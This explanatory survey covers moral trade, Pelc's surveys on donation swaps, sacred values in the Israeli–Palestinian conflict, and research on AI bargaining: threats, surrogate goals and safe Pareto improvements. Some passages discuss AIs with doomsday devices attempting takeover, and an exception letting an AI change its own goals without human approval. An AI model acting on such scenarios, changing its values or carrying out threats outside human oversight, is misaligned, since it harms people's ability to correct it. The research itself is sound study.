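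He calls the proposal highly speculative and is not convinced that the idea should change what people do. His simplest version, which is almost the same as Tomasik's rule, is to help others considerably when it takes little sacrifice and not to hurt them for small gains. He notes that this makes sense even for people who reject the whole argument about distant beings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research says the subject is not currently one of the center's priorities.

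## Do people trade with those whose morals they reject?

People who disagree about morality can agree to a moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better according to both parties' moral views. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally, but he eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as he eats no meat.

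Paul gives up meat, a small sacrifice for him, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Neither would have done this without the trade. Victoria cares about poverty, but only enough to give about $100 a year on her own. The trade roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Ord also counts trades in which only one party has a moral aim, such as Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat.

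Moral trade can work even when two people want opposite things, as in Ord's proposal that donors for and against gun control give their money to a charity they both like instead. The donors don't have to agree about how effective their campaigns are. Suppose each plans to give $1,000 and thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each then thinks the two gifts together achieve as much as an unopposed $500 for their own side. The deal would send $2,000 to the shared charity, so each should accept if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. Even a donor who thought the other side's money achieved nothing should accept if a dollar to the charity did more than half as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

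### Two kinds of trust

Victoria has to trust that Paul will stop eating meat, and Paul has to trust that she will give the money. Ord calls this factual trust. Shoppers need it too, but they can inspect apples before paying, while Victoria can't watch Paul's every meal. The friends can show each other receipts and end the deal if either cheats, which turns it into a repeated game. They could also leave deposits with a third party. If cheating is worth $200 to Paul and Victoria has a 10% chance of catching him, a deposit of more than $2,000 would remove his incentive to cheat.

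Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and he thinks it is harder to establish. A greengrocer wouldn't give away vegetables, but Paul himself may not know what he would have eaten next year without the deal, and no contract can settle that. A long series of dealings discourages cheating but also makes it harder to say what each person would otherwise have done. Ord expects the problem to be smallest in deals that last about a year, between friends or people whose character is well known.

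Some moral views make people easier to trust. Someone who thinks that lying and breaking promises are always wrong is a reliable partner. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, may be less reliable. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, it would be wrong to keep one's side of an unenforceable deal if breaking it did no harm to one's reputation.

A model in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), a draft by a political scientist at Oxford, shows that the two kinds of trust are connected. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100 for their own party and could agree to give it to public parks instead. Suppose each values a dollar for parks at 1, a dollar for their own party at 3 and a dollar for the other party at −3. The table gives the results in hundreds.

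| Donation deal | B gives to parks | B gives to party |
|---|---|---|
| A gives to parks | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A gives to party | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side needs factual trust. If each side instead valued a dollar for its own party at 0.5 and a dollar for the other party at −0.5, both would give to parks regardless of what the other did, and the deal would change nothing. In this model, both sides are tempted to break any deal that changes what they both do.

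### What Americans say they would accept

Pelc tested deals like this on about 4,300 Americans in two survey experiments in 2024. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give either to their political party or to their side of the abortion debate, while someone else planned to give $100 to the other side. Pelc asked whether they would agree that both donors give their money instead to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital. When the donations were for parties, 86% accepted, and when they were for abortion campaigns, 73% did.

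Before answering, some respondents read a short text about members of Congress trading votes, and the rest read about how a bill becomes law. Pelc expected the text about vote trading to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people significantly less willing to trade. The effect appeared mainly among people who put moral rules above results in their answers to other questions. They may have disliked vote trading in Congress too.

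Pelc designed the second experiment to make the deal less attractive. He ran it in the last days of the presidential campaign, recruited only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 in total), and offered public parks instead of a favourite charity. Even so, 83% accepted. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78% against 88%), but whether the partner was a strong or a moderate opponent made almost no difference. Pelc had expected strong partisans to be more reluctant, but in his model a deal that both sides keep is worth as much to them as to moderates, because the donations to the two parties cancel out however much each side cares. Their reluctance may therefore come from distrust, a belief that their own side spends money better, or dislike of the deal itself.

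In the first experiment, Pelc asked everyone, including those who had accepted, for the main reason they might hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side uses donations better | 12% | 14% |
| People should not make deals over moral or political beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
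| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones. That is true overall, but on abortion the two moral objections together (29%) were more common than distrust of Taylor.

The high acceptance rates are weaker evidence than they look. The money was imaginary, and respondents could only take the deal or give to their own side, not give to the charity regardless of what Taylor did. Someone who would rather help a children's hospital than a political party doesn't need a trade and could accept without conceding anything. Committed donors would be a better test. The closest group in the survey was the strong partisans, and most of them still accepted.

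The draft's introduction also reports that conservatives and people who put moral rules above outcomes were significantly less willing to trade, but the detailed results give little support for either claim. In the second experiment, the clearest difference by personal characteristics was that atheists were more willing to trade than believers.

Pelc also tested whether completing a trade makes people less hostile. Participants in the second experiment said whether the other party had some valid points, and whether they would do a paid online task with someone like their partner. Half answered before they heard of the deal, and half answered after learning that their partner had agreed to it. Those who answered afterwards were slightly friendlier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

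Pelc (2026) revised *Moral Trade Under Polarization* and presented it at Nuffield College, Oxford. In the new abstract, Pelc suggests that trading may itself reduce polarization by making people more tolerant. The two experiments described there have the same total sample as before, so this stronger claim probably comes from a new analysis of the old data. The earlier result is a reason to treat the new claim with caution.

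### Vote swaps and cancelled donations

Organised attempts at moral trade have stayed small, even if four in five people would accept such a trade. Before the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair helped voters in different states to swap votes. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could agree to vote for Al Gore, whom he preferred to George W. Bush. In return, a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader, who needed 5% of the vote to qualify for federal funding at the next election. The swap gave Gore a vote where it might affect the result, without reducing Nader's total.

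According to Ord, thousands of people could post offers on vote-swapping sites and find partners. But several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the constitutional right to free speech protects honest, unpaid vote swaps. By the time Ord wrote, neither Nader Trader nor VotePair was still running.

There were obstacles besides the law. Ballots are secret, so neither voter can check how the other voted, and two strangers may never deal with each other again. Legislators, who can usually see how their colleagues vote and will need their support on later bills, trade votes routinely.

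A scheme to cancel out opposing donations made even less progress. Eric Zolt, a law professor at UCLA, created the website Repledge before the 2012 presidential election. Democrats and Republicans would pledge money to their parties, and the site would send equal amounts from each side to charities instead. If Republicans pledged $1.2 million and Democrats $1 million, charities would get $2 million and the Republicans would get the remaining $200,000.

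The site never made a trade, and accounts differ on why. Ord writes that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on Zolt's questions about the law, and presumes that legal doubts ended the project. Pelc writes that the commission eventually approved it and that Zolt lacked the roughly $2 million he needed, mostly for a system to take card payments.

Repledge would also have faced the problem of counterfactual trust. A Democrat who never intended to support her party could pledge $100, cancel $100 of Republican money and see $200 go to charity. Republicans who suspected this would have less reason to take part, although they could do the same. Ord suggests that later schemes could let donors set their own terms, for example by offering to cancel each of their dollars against 80 cents from the other side. He knew of no legal barrier to a similar scheme for causes outside elections, such as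 gun control.

Moral trade has reached a larger scale among organisations and governments. Pelc describes an early example from 1987. The charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed. Factual trust is probably easier to establish in these deals, because governments and charities can sign formal agreements and outsiders can check whether a forest is still standing.

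Pelc also argues that political polarization makes moral trade harder. A vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can easily trade, because each hardly cares about the other's cause. As more issues divide along party lines, opponents can find fewer causes that one side values and the other is willing to support.

### Sacred values

The offer of a trade offends some people. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out weighing it against ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets such a value against an ordinary one, as when someone offers money for a vote, a human organ or the right to adopt a child. In two experiments, people reacted to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and then tried to reaffirm their own values. Tetlock and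 colleagues propose that people feel tainted by merely considering such an offer, even if they refuse it. Onlookers are also angrier the longer someone takes to refuse.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how people react to such offers in a real conflict. It surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises in question, and 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees were "moral absolutists", who would reject a compromise however much it benefited their people.

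Each person responded to one randomly chosen version of a hypothetical peace deal. A third saw only the painful compromise, a third saw the same compromise with an added benefit, usually money, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives one deal for each group. All three deals would create a Palestinian state beside Israel.

| Group | Compromise | Added money | Symbolic concession |
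|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
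| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |

Among settlers and students who were not absolutists, the added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition. Among absolutists in all three groups, it increased both. The symbolic concession instead cut the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust by about half, and the odds that absolutist settlers would strongly support a violent response by about three quarters. It also cut the odds that absolutist refugees would report joy at news of a suicide attack by about half.

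These results support Tomasik's suggestion that people who won't sell a sacred value may exchange it for another. But Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, not acceptance, so the concessions may have reduced hostility to the deals without making them acceptable. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a predicted effect to count as significant. And the concessions may not have been purely symbolic, since a settler could reasonably expect fewer future demands from Palestinians who had renounced the right of return. However, the concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deals would succeed, which is evidence against this last possibility.

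Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, report that material offers also backfired in studies of Iran's nuclear programme, Islamic law in Indonesia, and disputes between Hindus and Muslims in India. These results support the earlier findings, but two of the three authors had run the original experiments, so replications by unconnected teams would be more convincing. Sheikh and colleagues also report a result that complicates the earlier findings, which is that offers of material benefits for giving up the Palestinian right of return backfired even among people who did not class it as sacred.

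Other psychologists suspect that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred" and that people would give them up for a high enough price. Tetlock wrote in a 2003 paper, quoted in Then Do Better's *Taboo Cognition, Tetlock*, that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or as a tragic necessity. In an auction described in *The price of your soul*, participants could earn up to $100 by signing away positions they had taken earlier. Most refused to sell all of them, even though signing committed them to nothing. Responses clustered at $1 and at outright refusal, and asking prices became rarer towards $100, so a higher limit would probably not have persuaded people to sell many more. People seem to hold some values that they won't sell for sums like these, but $100 is a weak test of what they would do under the pressures of a war.

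Negotiators need to know what the other side holds sacred before they offer to pay for it. Some leaders have said they want recognition first. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Others have ruled out any exchange. *What Sustains Wars* quotes a 2009 interview with Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who said he would never accept the existence of Israel.

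### Complicity and bad incentives

Even someone willing to hear an offer may think that accepting it would make her complicit in wrongdoing. An opponent of abortion might believe she has a duty to defend the unborn and would be abandoning them if she withdrew her donation, however many sick children the money helped. Ord replies that people can refuse any trade that requires them to do something they consider wrong and still have many others to choose from. Victoria, for example, does nothing wrong by her own standards when she gives to the poor. But this reply doesn't help the opponent of abortion if she considers her donation a strict duty.

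The disagreement is sharpest when a trade requires someone to do what she opposes. Suppose two people offer to give up meat if Victoria starts eating it. If she cares only about how much animals suffer, she should accept. If she thinks eating meat is wrong in itself, she should refuse, even though she expects more animals to suffer as a result. Ord's argument does not require her to accept.

A related objection is that Paul's vegetarianism has no moral worth because he didn't give up meat for the animals' sake. Ord answers that Victoria's success in persuading him may still have moral worth, and that it would be strange to deny that a world where animals suffer less is in some way better. Societies also give people selfish reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing what is just, even if they start for the wrong reasons,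 so Paul might come to care about animals.

Moral trade could also encourage the behaviour it aims to stop. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing so in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to give it up. Ord expects this to reduce the benefits of moral trade but not to make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. But they might not notice the harm. Victoria can see that Paul has stopped eating meat, but she can't easily count the strangers who started because they heard about his deal.

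## How can threats and failed bargains be made less harmful?

Some bargains will fail even when both parties want a deal. They may misjudge each other or disagree about what is fair, and one of them may ignore a threat that the other then carries out. The parties can try to limit the damage from such failures rather than prevent every one. Most research on how to do this comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk and focuses on AI systems, which might be able to make binding commitments and inspect each other in ways that people can't.

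### Why anyone carries out a threat

Clifton models a threat as a game between a Target, which has some resources, and a Threatener, which demands them. Each cell of the payoff table lists the Target's utility first.

| Threat game | Threatener makes a threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the Threatener makes a threat and the Target gives in. In another, the Target is determined to refuse, so the Threatener makes no threat. But if each side acts according to the equilibrium it prefers, the Target refuses, the Threatener carries out the threat, and both get their worst possible result.

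If the Target refuses, the Threatener may carry out the threat even though it loses 2 and gains nothing by doing so. It may want a reputation for keeping its word, or may have bound itself in advance. People also punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other typically refuses an unfair offer, even though neither player then gets anything. Clifton suggests that AI systems might behave similarly if people supervise them or if they learn by interacting with other agents.

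An effective threat is aimed at what the threatened group values most. If that group cares most about preventing suffering, a failed threat could cause great suffering that neither side wanted.

### Locking in a demand

Binding commitments can help two sides keep a deal, but can also trap them in a conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes two AIs competing for a resource. Each can build a successor that will demand 60% of it no matter what. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands, which total 120%, before either finds out about the other's.

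This can happen even if both AIs weigh the risk carefully. Suppose each can either lock in a demand for 60% of a resource or stay flexible. Two flexible AIs split the resource evenly, and a flexible AI accepts 40% from a rival that has locked in its demand. If both lock in, they fight and get nothing. Let *q* be the probability an AI assigns to its rival locking in. Locking in is worth 60(1 − *q*), while staying flexible is worth 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q*, or 50 − 10*q*. Locking in is better if *q* is below 20%, so if both AIs put *q* below 20%, both will lock in and get nothing.

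Each AI could commit to demanding 60% unless it finds that its rival has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni points out that a rival who saw this escape clause could exploit it by making a high demand, so each AI might prefer a commitment without one.

Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which each side carries out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split. This works if both sides name the same split. If they use different standards of fairness, or estimate the payoffs slightly differently, they may still end up in conflict.

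Human societies support some kinds of commitment but not others. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible, but that the law doesn't usually let people make a threat credible by agreeing to go to prison if they don't carry it out. AI systems that could make any commitment would lack this safeguard.

### Programs that read each other

A safer kind of commitment is conditional on what the other side has committed to. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied such commitments using program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

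Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier discussion of repeated games, but only once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium of the program game, called a program equilibrium. The players can cooperate without a court and without expecting to meet again.

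This program is fragile, because a trivial difference between the two texts makes both players defect. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against a program that always defects. And the code might not control what its owner does. Clifton imagines two robots that move by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code but may be unable to verify that the code determines which button the other presses.

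DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest that people could use similar commitments in other settings. For example, a country could pass a climate bill that binds it only if other countries pass suitable bills.

They also show that programs that can read each other may still fail to reach a bargain. In their example, two people each send an AI assistant to arrange a meeting.

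| Scheduling game | B picks slot 1 | B picks slot 2 | B picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A could submit a program that picks slot 2 if B's program always picks slot 2, and otherwise picks slot 1. If B expects this, B does best to submit a program that always picks slot 2. Likewise, if A expects B to submit a similar program that favors slot 2, A does best to submit one that always picks slot 1. If both expect the other's program to adapt, they submit programs that always pick different slots, and they don't meet.

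### Surrogate goals

A party can protect what it cares about by adopting a surrogate goal, which is a new goal meant to give threateners something else to target. Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. For example, the party might come to hate the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. If a threat fails, the threatener carries it out by making the sphere, which does no real damage.

In Clifton's version of the threat game, the Target delegates its decisions to a representative with a surrogate goal. The table shows what happens if the representative refuses to give in.

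| Threat carried out against | Target | Representative | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real goal | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| The surrogate goal | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

If the representative gives in, the Target loses 5 and the Threatener gains 5, whichever goal the Threatener threatens. The Threatener therefore never does worse by threatening the surrogate goal, and does slightly better if the representative refuses.

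Suppose the Threatener always makes a threat and the representative gives in half the time. The Target loses 7.5 on average when the threats are against its real goal, but only 2.5 when they are against the surrogate. The Threatener's average gain barely changes, from 1.5 to 1.55. A surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that fail, but it doesn't stop extortion, because the Target still loses resources whenever its representative gives in.

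The representative must respond to surrogate threats as the Target would respond to real ones. If it gives in less often, the Threatener may go back to threatening the real goal, and if it gives in more often, it encourages threats. DiGiovanni notes that to achieve this, an AI needs only a believable policy of responding to surrogate threats as if they were real, not a general change in its preferences.

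### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how parties bargain that leaves none worse off than under their original strategies, whatever those were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) study players who let representatives play a game for them but don't know how those representatives will play. The players can change which options the representatives may choose and which payoffs they pursue. New instructions are an SPI if they are certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original instructions would, however the representatives play.

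In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game, two sides want the same territory. Each decides whether to demand it and whether to raise an army.

| Demand Game | B demands, armed | B refrains, armed | B demands, unarmed | B refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demands, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| A refrains, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| A demands, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
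| A refrains, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by raising an army and making no demands than by going unarmed, whatever the other side does. Sensible representatives will therefore both arm, which leaves the four cells at the top left. These form a game of Chicken, in which both sides get −3 if both make demands.

The players can improve on this by telling their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side, although it is really worth 1. Neither player could safely disarm alone, so each makes its instructions conditional on the other's.

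| Representatives' choices | Players' payoffs before | Payoffs representatives now pursue | Players' payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives pursue the same payoffs as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same demands. If they would have fought, each player now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise the players get what they would have got before.

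How much the players gain depends on how often both representatives make demands. If each does so one time in four, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random, they clash one time in 16, and the change raises each player's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both always make demands, it raises the payoff from −3 to 1. The players don't need to estimate these odds, because the change can't hurt either of them. They could instead agree that both representatives will refrain from making demands, which gives each player 1, but a player who expected its own representative to win the territory for a payoff of 2 would reject that agreement.

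Unlike the bargaining rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, an SPI also doesn't require the sides to agree on what is fair. Each side keeps its original demand, and only the outcome when those demands are incompatible changes. DiGiovanni suggests that single combat between champions may be a historical precedent, as may counting coup, a custom of some peoples of the North American Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. He acknowledges important differences.

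### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask whether players who do form beliefs about each other would choose to use SPIs. They study programs that can renegotiate, each containing a default program that represents its owner's original way of bargaining. When two of these programs meet, they compute what would happen if both followed their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful, they search for a Pareto improvement on it. If they can't agree on one, they follow their defaults.

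In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs are deciding what values to give a successor. A insists on 50% of the influence over those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both can renegotiate, they still make the same demands and fail to agree, but then try to take over without using doomsday devices. The result may be terrible, but it is better for both than certain destruction.

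DiGiovanni and colleagues first prove that a player expects to do at least as well with some program that can renegotiate as with one that can't. They assume that no one punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. The player then loses nothing if the other side won't renegotiate, and may gain if the other side accepts the same improvement. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate.

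The players must still agree on an improvement. If the two stubborn programs in the scheduling game renegotiate, A would prefer slot 1 and B would prefer slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list several outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the best outcomes they share.

The main theorem in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, is that players will be willing to use programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. The minimum is the lowest payoff that player could get anywhere on the Pareto frontier, which they describe as what the player would get from its least preferred trade. In the scheduling game, slots 1 and 2 are on the frontier, and each player gets a payoff of either 1 or 3 from them,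 so the minimum for each player is 1, the same payoff they get from slot 3.

A can safely offer slot 3 as a fallback because it doesn't reward B for being stubborn. B gets 1 from slot 3, no more than it would get by accepting slot 1. If A also offered a fallback worth 2 to B, B might refuse slot 1 in the hope of getting 2. A's offer also has to depend on B's program. If A offered slot 3 to everyone, A might end up there with a partner who would have accepted slot 1.

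The theorem also assumes that each player is certain the other won't respond to an additional fallback by withdrawing better offers. It assumes too that both know all the payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and submit their own programs independently. Even under these assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may get no more than the minimum.

That minimum can be very low. In the Demand Game, an armed side gets 5 against an unarmed one, which is the most it can get, so this outcome is on the Pareto frontier even though the unarmed side gets −5. Each side's guaranteed minimum is therefore −5, which is worse than the −3 it would get from war, so the theorem does not rule out war here.

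### The 2026 agenda and tests of language models

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without anyone's help, but early AIs or their developers could accidentally make this impossible. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests letting the AI adopt surrogate goals when it cannot consult humans, and he thinks this exception would add very little risk. But the AI might have to judge whether the exception applied, and a badly designed AI might misuse it.

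Under the April 2026 agenda, researchers will test whether current language models behave in ways that could rule out SPIs, study when agents would choose to use SPIs, and prepare to delegate more of this research to AI assistants. They also plan to explain to AI companies how to keep SPIs possible when doing so takes little effort.

In the planned tests of behaviour, a model fails if it recommends a commitment that could unwisely rule out SPIs, even if the user asked for that commitment, or if it doesn't suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. To test reasoning, researchers might explain SPIs to a model and ask whether a particular proposal is one, or check whether the model treats disputed claims about SPIs as settled. They might also check whether it makes a high-stakes commitment without looking for alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

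DiGiovanni plans to begin with conversations and then test AI agents that negotiate with each other and delegate tasks to other agents. Later tests would use more complex simulations, such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether models do better when their instructions include material about SPIs.

There is little evidence from these tests so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial work on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no failure rates. It also says that very limited staff time is slowing the research. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) offers a workflow for further tests and a rough account of what should count as a clear failure.

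The agenda reports an informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. DiGiovanni warns that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. The tests therefore can't yet show how likely AI systems are to rule out SPIs in real negotiations.

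### Would less harmful conflict encourage tougher demands?

If failed bargains do less damage, the parties may take more risks. Suppose that in the contest over 60% of a resource, a clash leaves each AI with 30 instead of 0. An AI is now better off locking in its demand if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is below 50%. When a clash left each with 0, that chance had to be below 20%.

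| When both AIs lock in, each gets | How often each locks in | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48 |
| 30 | 50% | 45 |
| 30, with no change in behaviour | 20% | 49.2 |

The first two rows show the equilibrium in which each AI chooses at random. Clashes do less damage in the second row, but they are so much more common that both AIs end up worse off. Milder clashes leave the AIs better off only if each locks in less than about 32% of the time. The last row shows the result if they lock in no more often than before.

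An SPI is meant to leave each side's demands unchanged, but it is hard to say what this requires. DiGiovanni describes two possible standards. Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demand whether or not its rival takes part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its rival would not take part.

An AI could meet the first standard but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% from every rival because it expects most of them to take part, even though it would demand only 50% from a rival it knew would not. Researchers haven't settled whether the second standard is necessary. If it is, an AI may need to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding on its demands. Otherwise, it could make extreme demands, knowing that any threats they provoked would target a goal it doesn't yet care about.

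Surrogate goals could also lead to more threats. In Clifton's example, the Threatener gives up almost as much by threatening the surrogate as by threatening the real goal. But in practice, people may avoid making threats because they fear punishment or retaliation for carrying them out, or because they don't want to cause harm. They would have less reason to hold back if the threat were only to make a platinum sphere. The Target could then face more threats and lose more by giving in to them.

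### From models to real rivals

Parties may disagree about which safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to use. The minimum payoff in DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem limits the damage from this disagreement, but the parties can still argue over any better outcome. A rival might also break the assumption that no one punishes renegotiation. DiGiovanni suggests that the rival might bargain harder against anyone who uses SPIs, without examining each program closely.

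Oesterheld has also pointed out that although an SPI is better than the original instructions, a player might prefer a third option. In the Demand Game, for example, a player who expects its rival to refrain from making a demand might tell its representative always to make one. That the SPI is better than the original instructions doesn't show why this player should choose it over always demanding. Renegotiating programs may help because players can add renegotiation to any original strategy, including a very aggressive one.

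Each player also needs to know how its rival would have behaved in other circumstances. Otherwise, it can't be sure the rival hasn't increased its demands because of the SPI. This resembles the counterfactual trust that moral trade requires. A player can read a short program to see what it would do in each case, but today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, and no one can read their goals from their code in the same way. DiGiovanni suggests it might be enough to verify that an AI has adopted a surrogate goal and has full authority to act on it. That might be easier than predicting everything the AI would do, but it would still require a reliable way to inspect its goals.

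The models leave out other features of real conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes two agents with fully credible commitments and no private information. According to the paper, real agents will often have private information and make less credible commitments, but this is unlikely to change which interventions are most promising. That still needs to be shown, because private information is one of Fearon's main explanations for war and could also leave a threatener unsure whether a surrogate goal was genuine.

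Some threateners want to cause the harm they threaten. A state that wants revenge would gain nothing from attacking a harmless substitute, so a surrogate goal would not protect its enemy.

Clifton warns that research on commitments could also make threats more common or more effective, and that applying idealised models too literally can be dangerous, as some critics say happened in Cold War strategy. DiGiovanni asks AI companies only to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, which would leave time to find out whether they work.

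## Do bargains among the powerful protect those without power?

A party's share of a bargain depends on what it could get without one. A pig can't hold out for better terms, and neither can someone who will be born in 2200 or a digital mind whose owner can switch it off. Their interests count in a deal only as far as one of the parties cares about them. A deal can therefore benefit every party and still be terrible for those outside it. For example, the trade between farmers, shops and customers harms animals on a vast scale.

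Tomasik accepts that compromises favour the powerful, even when a person's values count every organism equally. His example of a race between animal welfarists and deep ecologists shows how this affects the animals, which take no part in the bargain. The table applies Nash's bargaining rule to his frontier at different odds of winning the race.

| Welfarists' chance of winning | Welfarists get | Ecologists get |
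|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | 6.1 | 99.6 |
| 5% | 14.7 | 97.8 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| 50% | 60.8 | 63.1 |

Animals benefit a good deal here even if the welfarists have little power. With a 1% chance of winning, the welfarists get six points, because the ecologists lose almost nothing by making the first few concessions. On a straight frontier, the welfarists would get only one point. If they have no power at all, the animals get nothing, however easy it would be to help them. The points also measure what the welfarists want for animals, which may differ from what is good for them. For example, the welfarists could be wrong to think that wild animals would be better off without most of their habitats, and the animals could not correct them.

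### Paying to prevent suffering

Tomasik also considers digital minds, since future groups may want to run programs with "suffering subroutines", parts that suffer while they do useful work. He compares this suffering to pollution. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if clean air is worth more to a factory's neighbors than polluting saves the factory, the neighbors can sometimes pay it to pollute less, and both sides gain. Similarly, people who mainly want to reduce suffering could give up some of the stars and planets they might have controlled in exchange for others using programs that need slightly more resources but don't suffer.

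Whether they have enough resources to do this depends on how much more the painless programs require. Suppose these people control 5% of all resources, and everyone else would need 2% more resources to do the same work painlessly. Making up the difference would take 1.9% of all resources. If painless programs needed 10% more, it would take 9.5%, and the group could prevent only about half of the suffering even if it used everything it had.

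Those who run the painful programs lose nothing under this arrangement, because people who care about the victims pay them to stop. Some people might even write painful programs to collect money for switching them off.

Politics can produce a similar compromise. In another of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners want the method banned. After a long fight, the legislature allows it only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it. This prevents much of the suffering, but some robots still suffer, and the number depends on how strong the campaigners are.

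### Will the powerful come to care?

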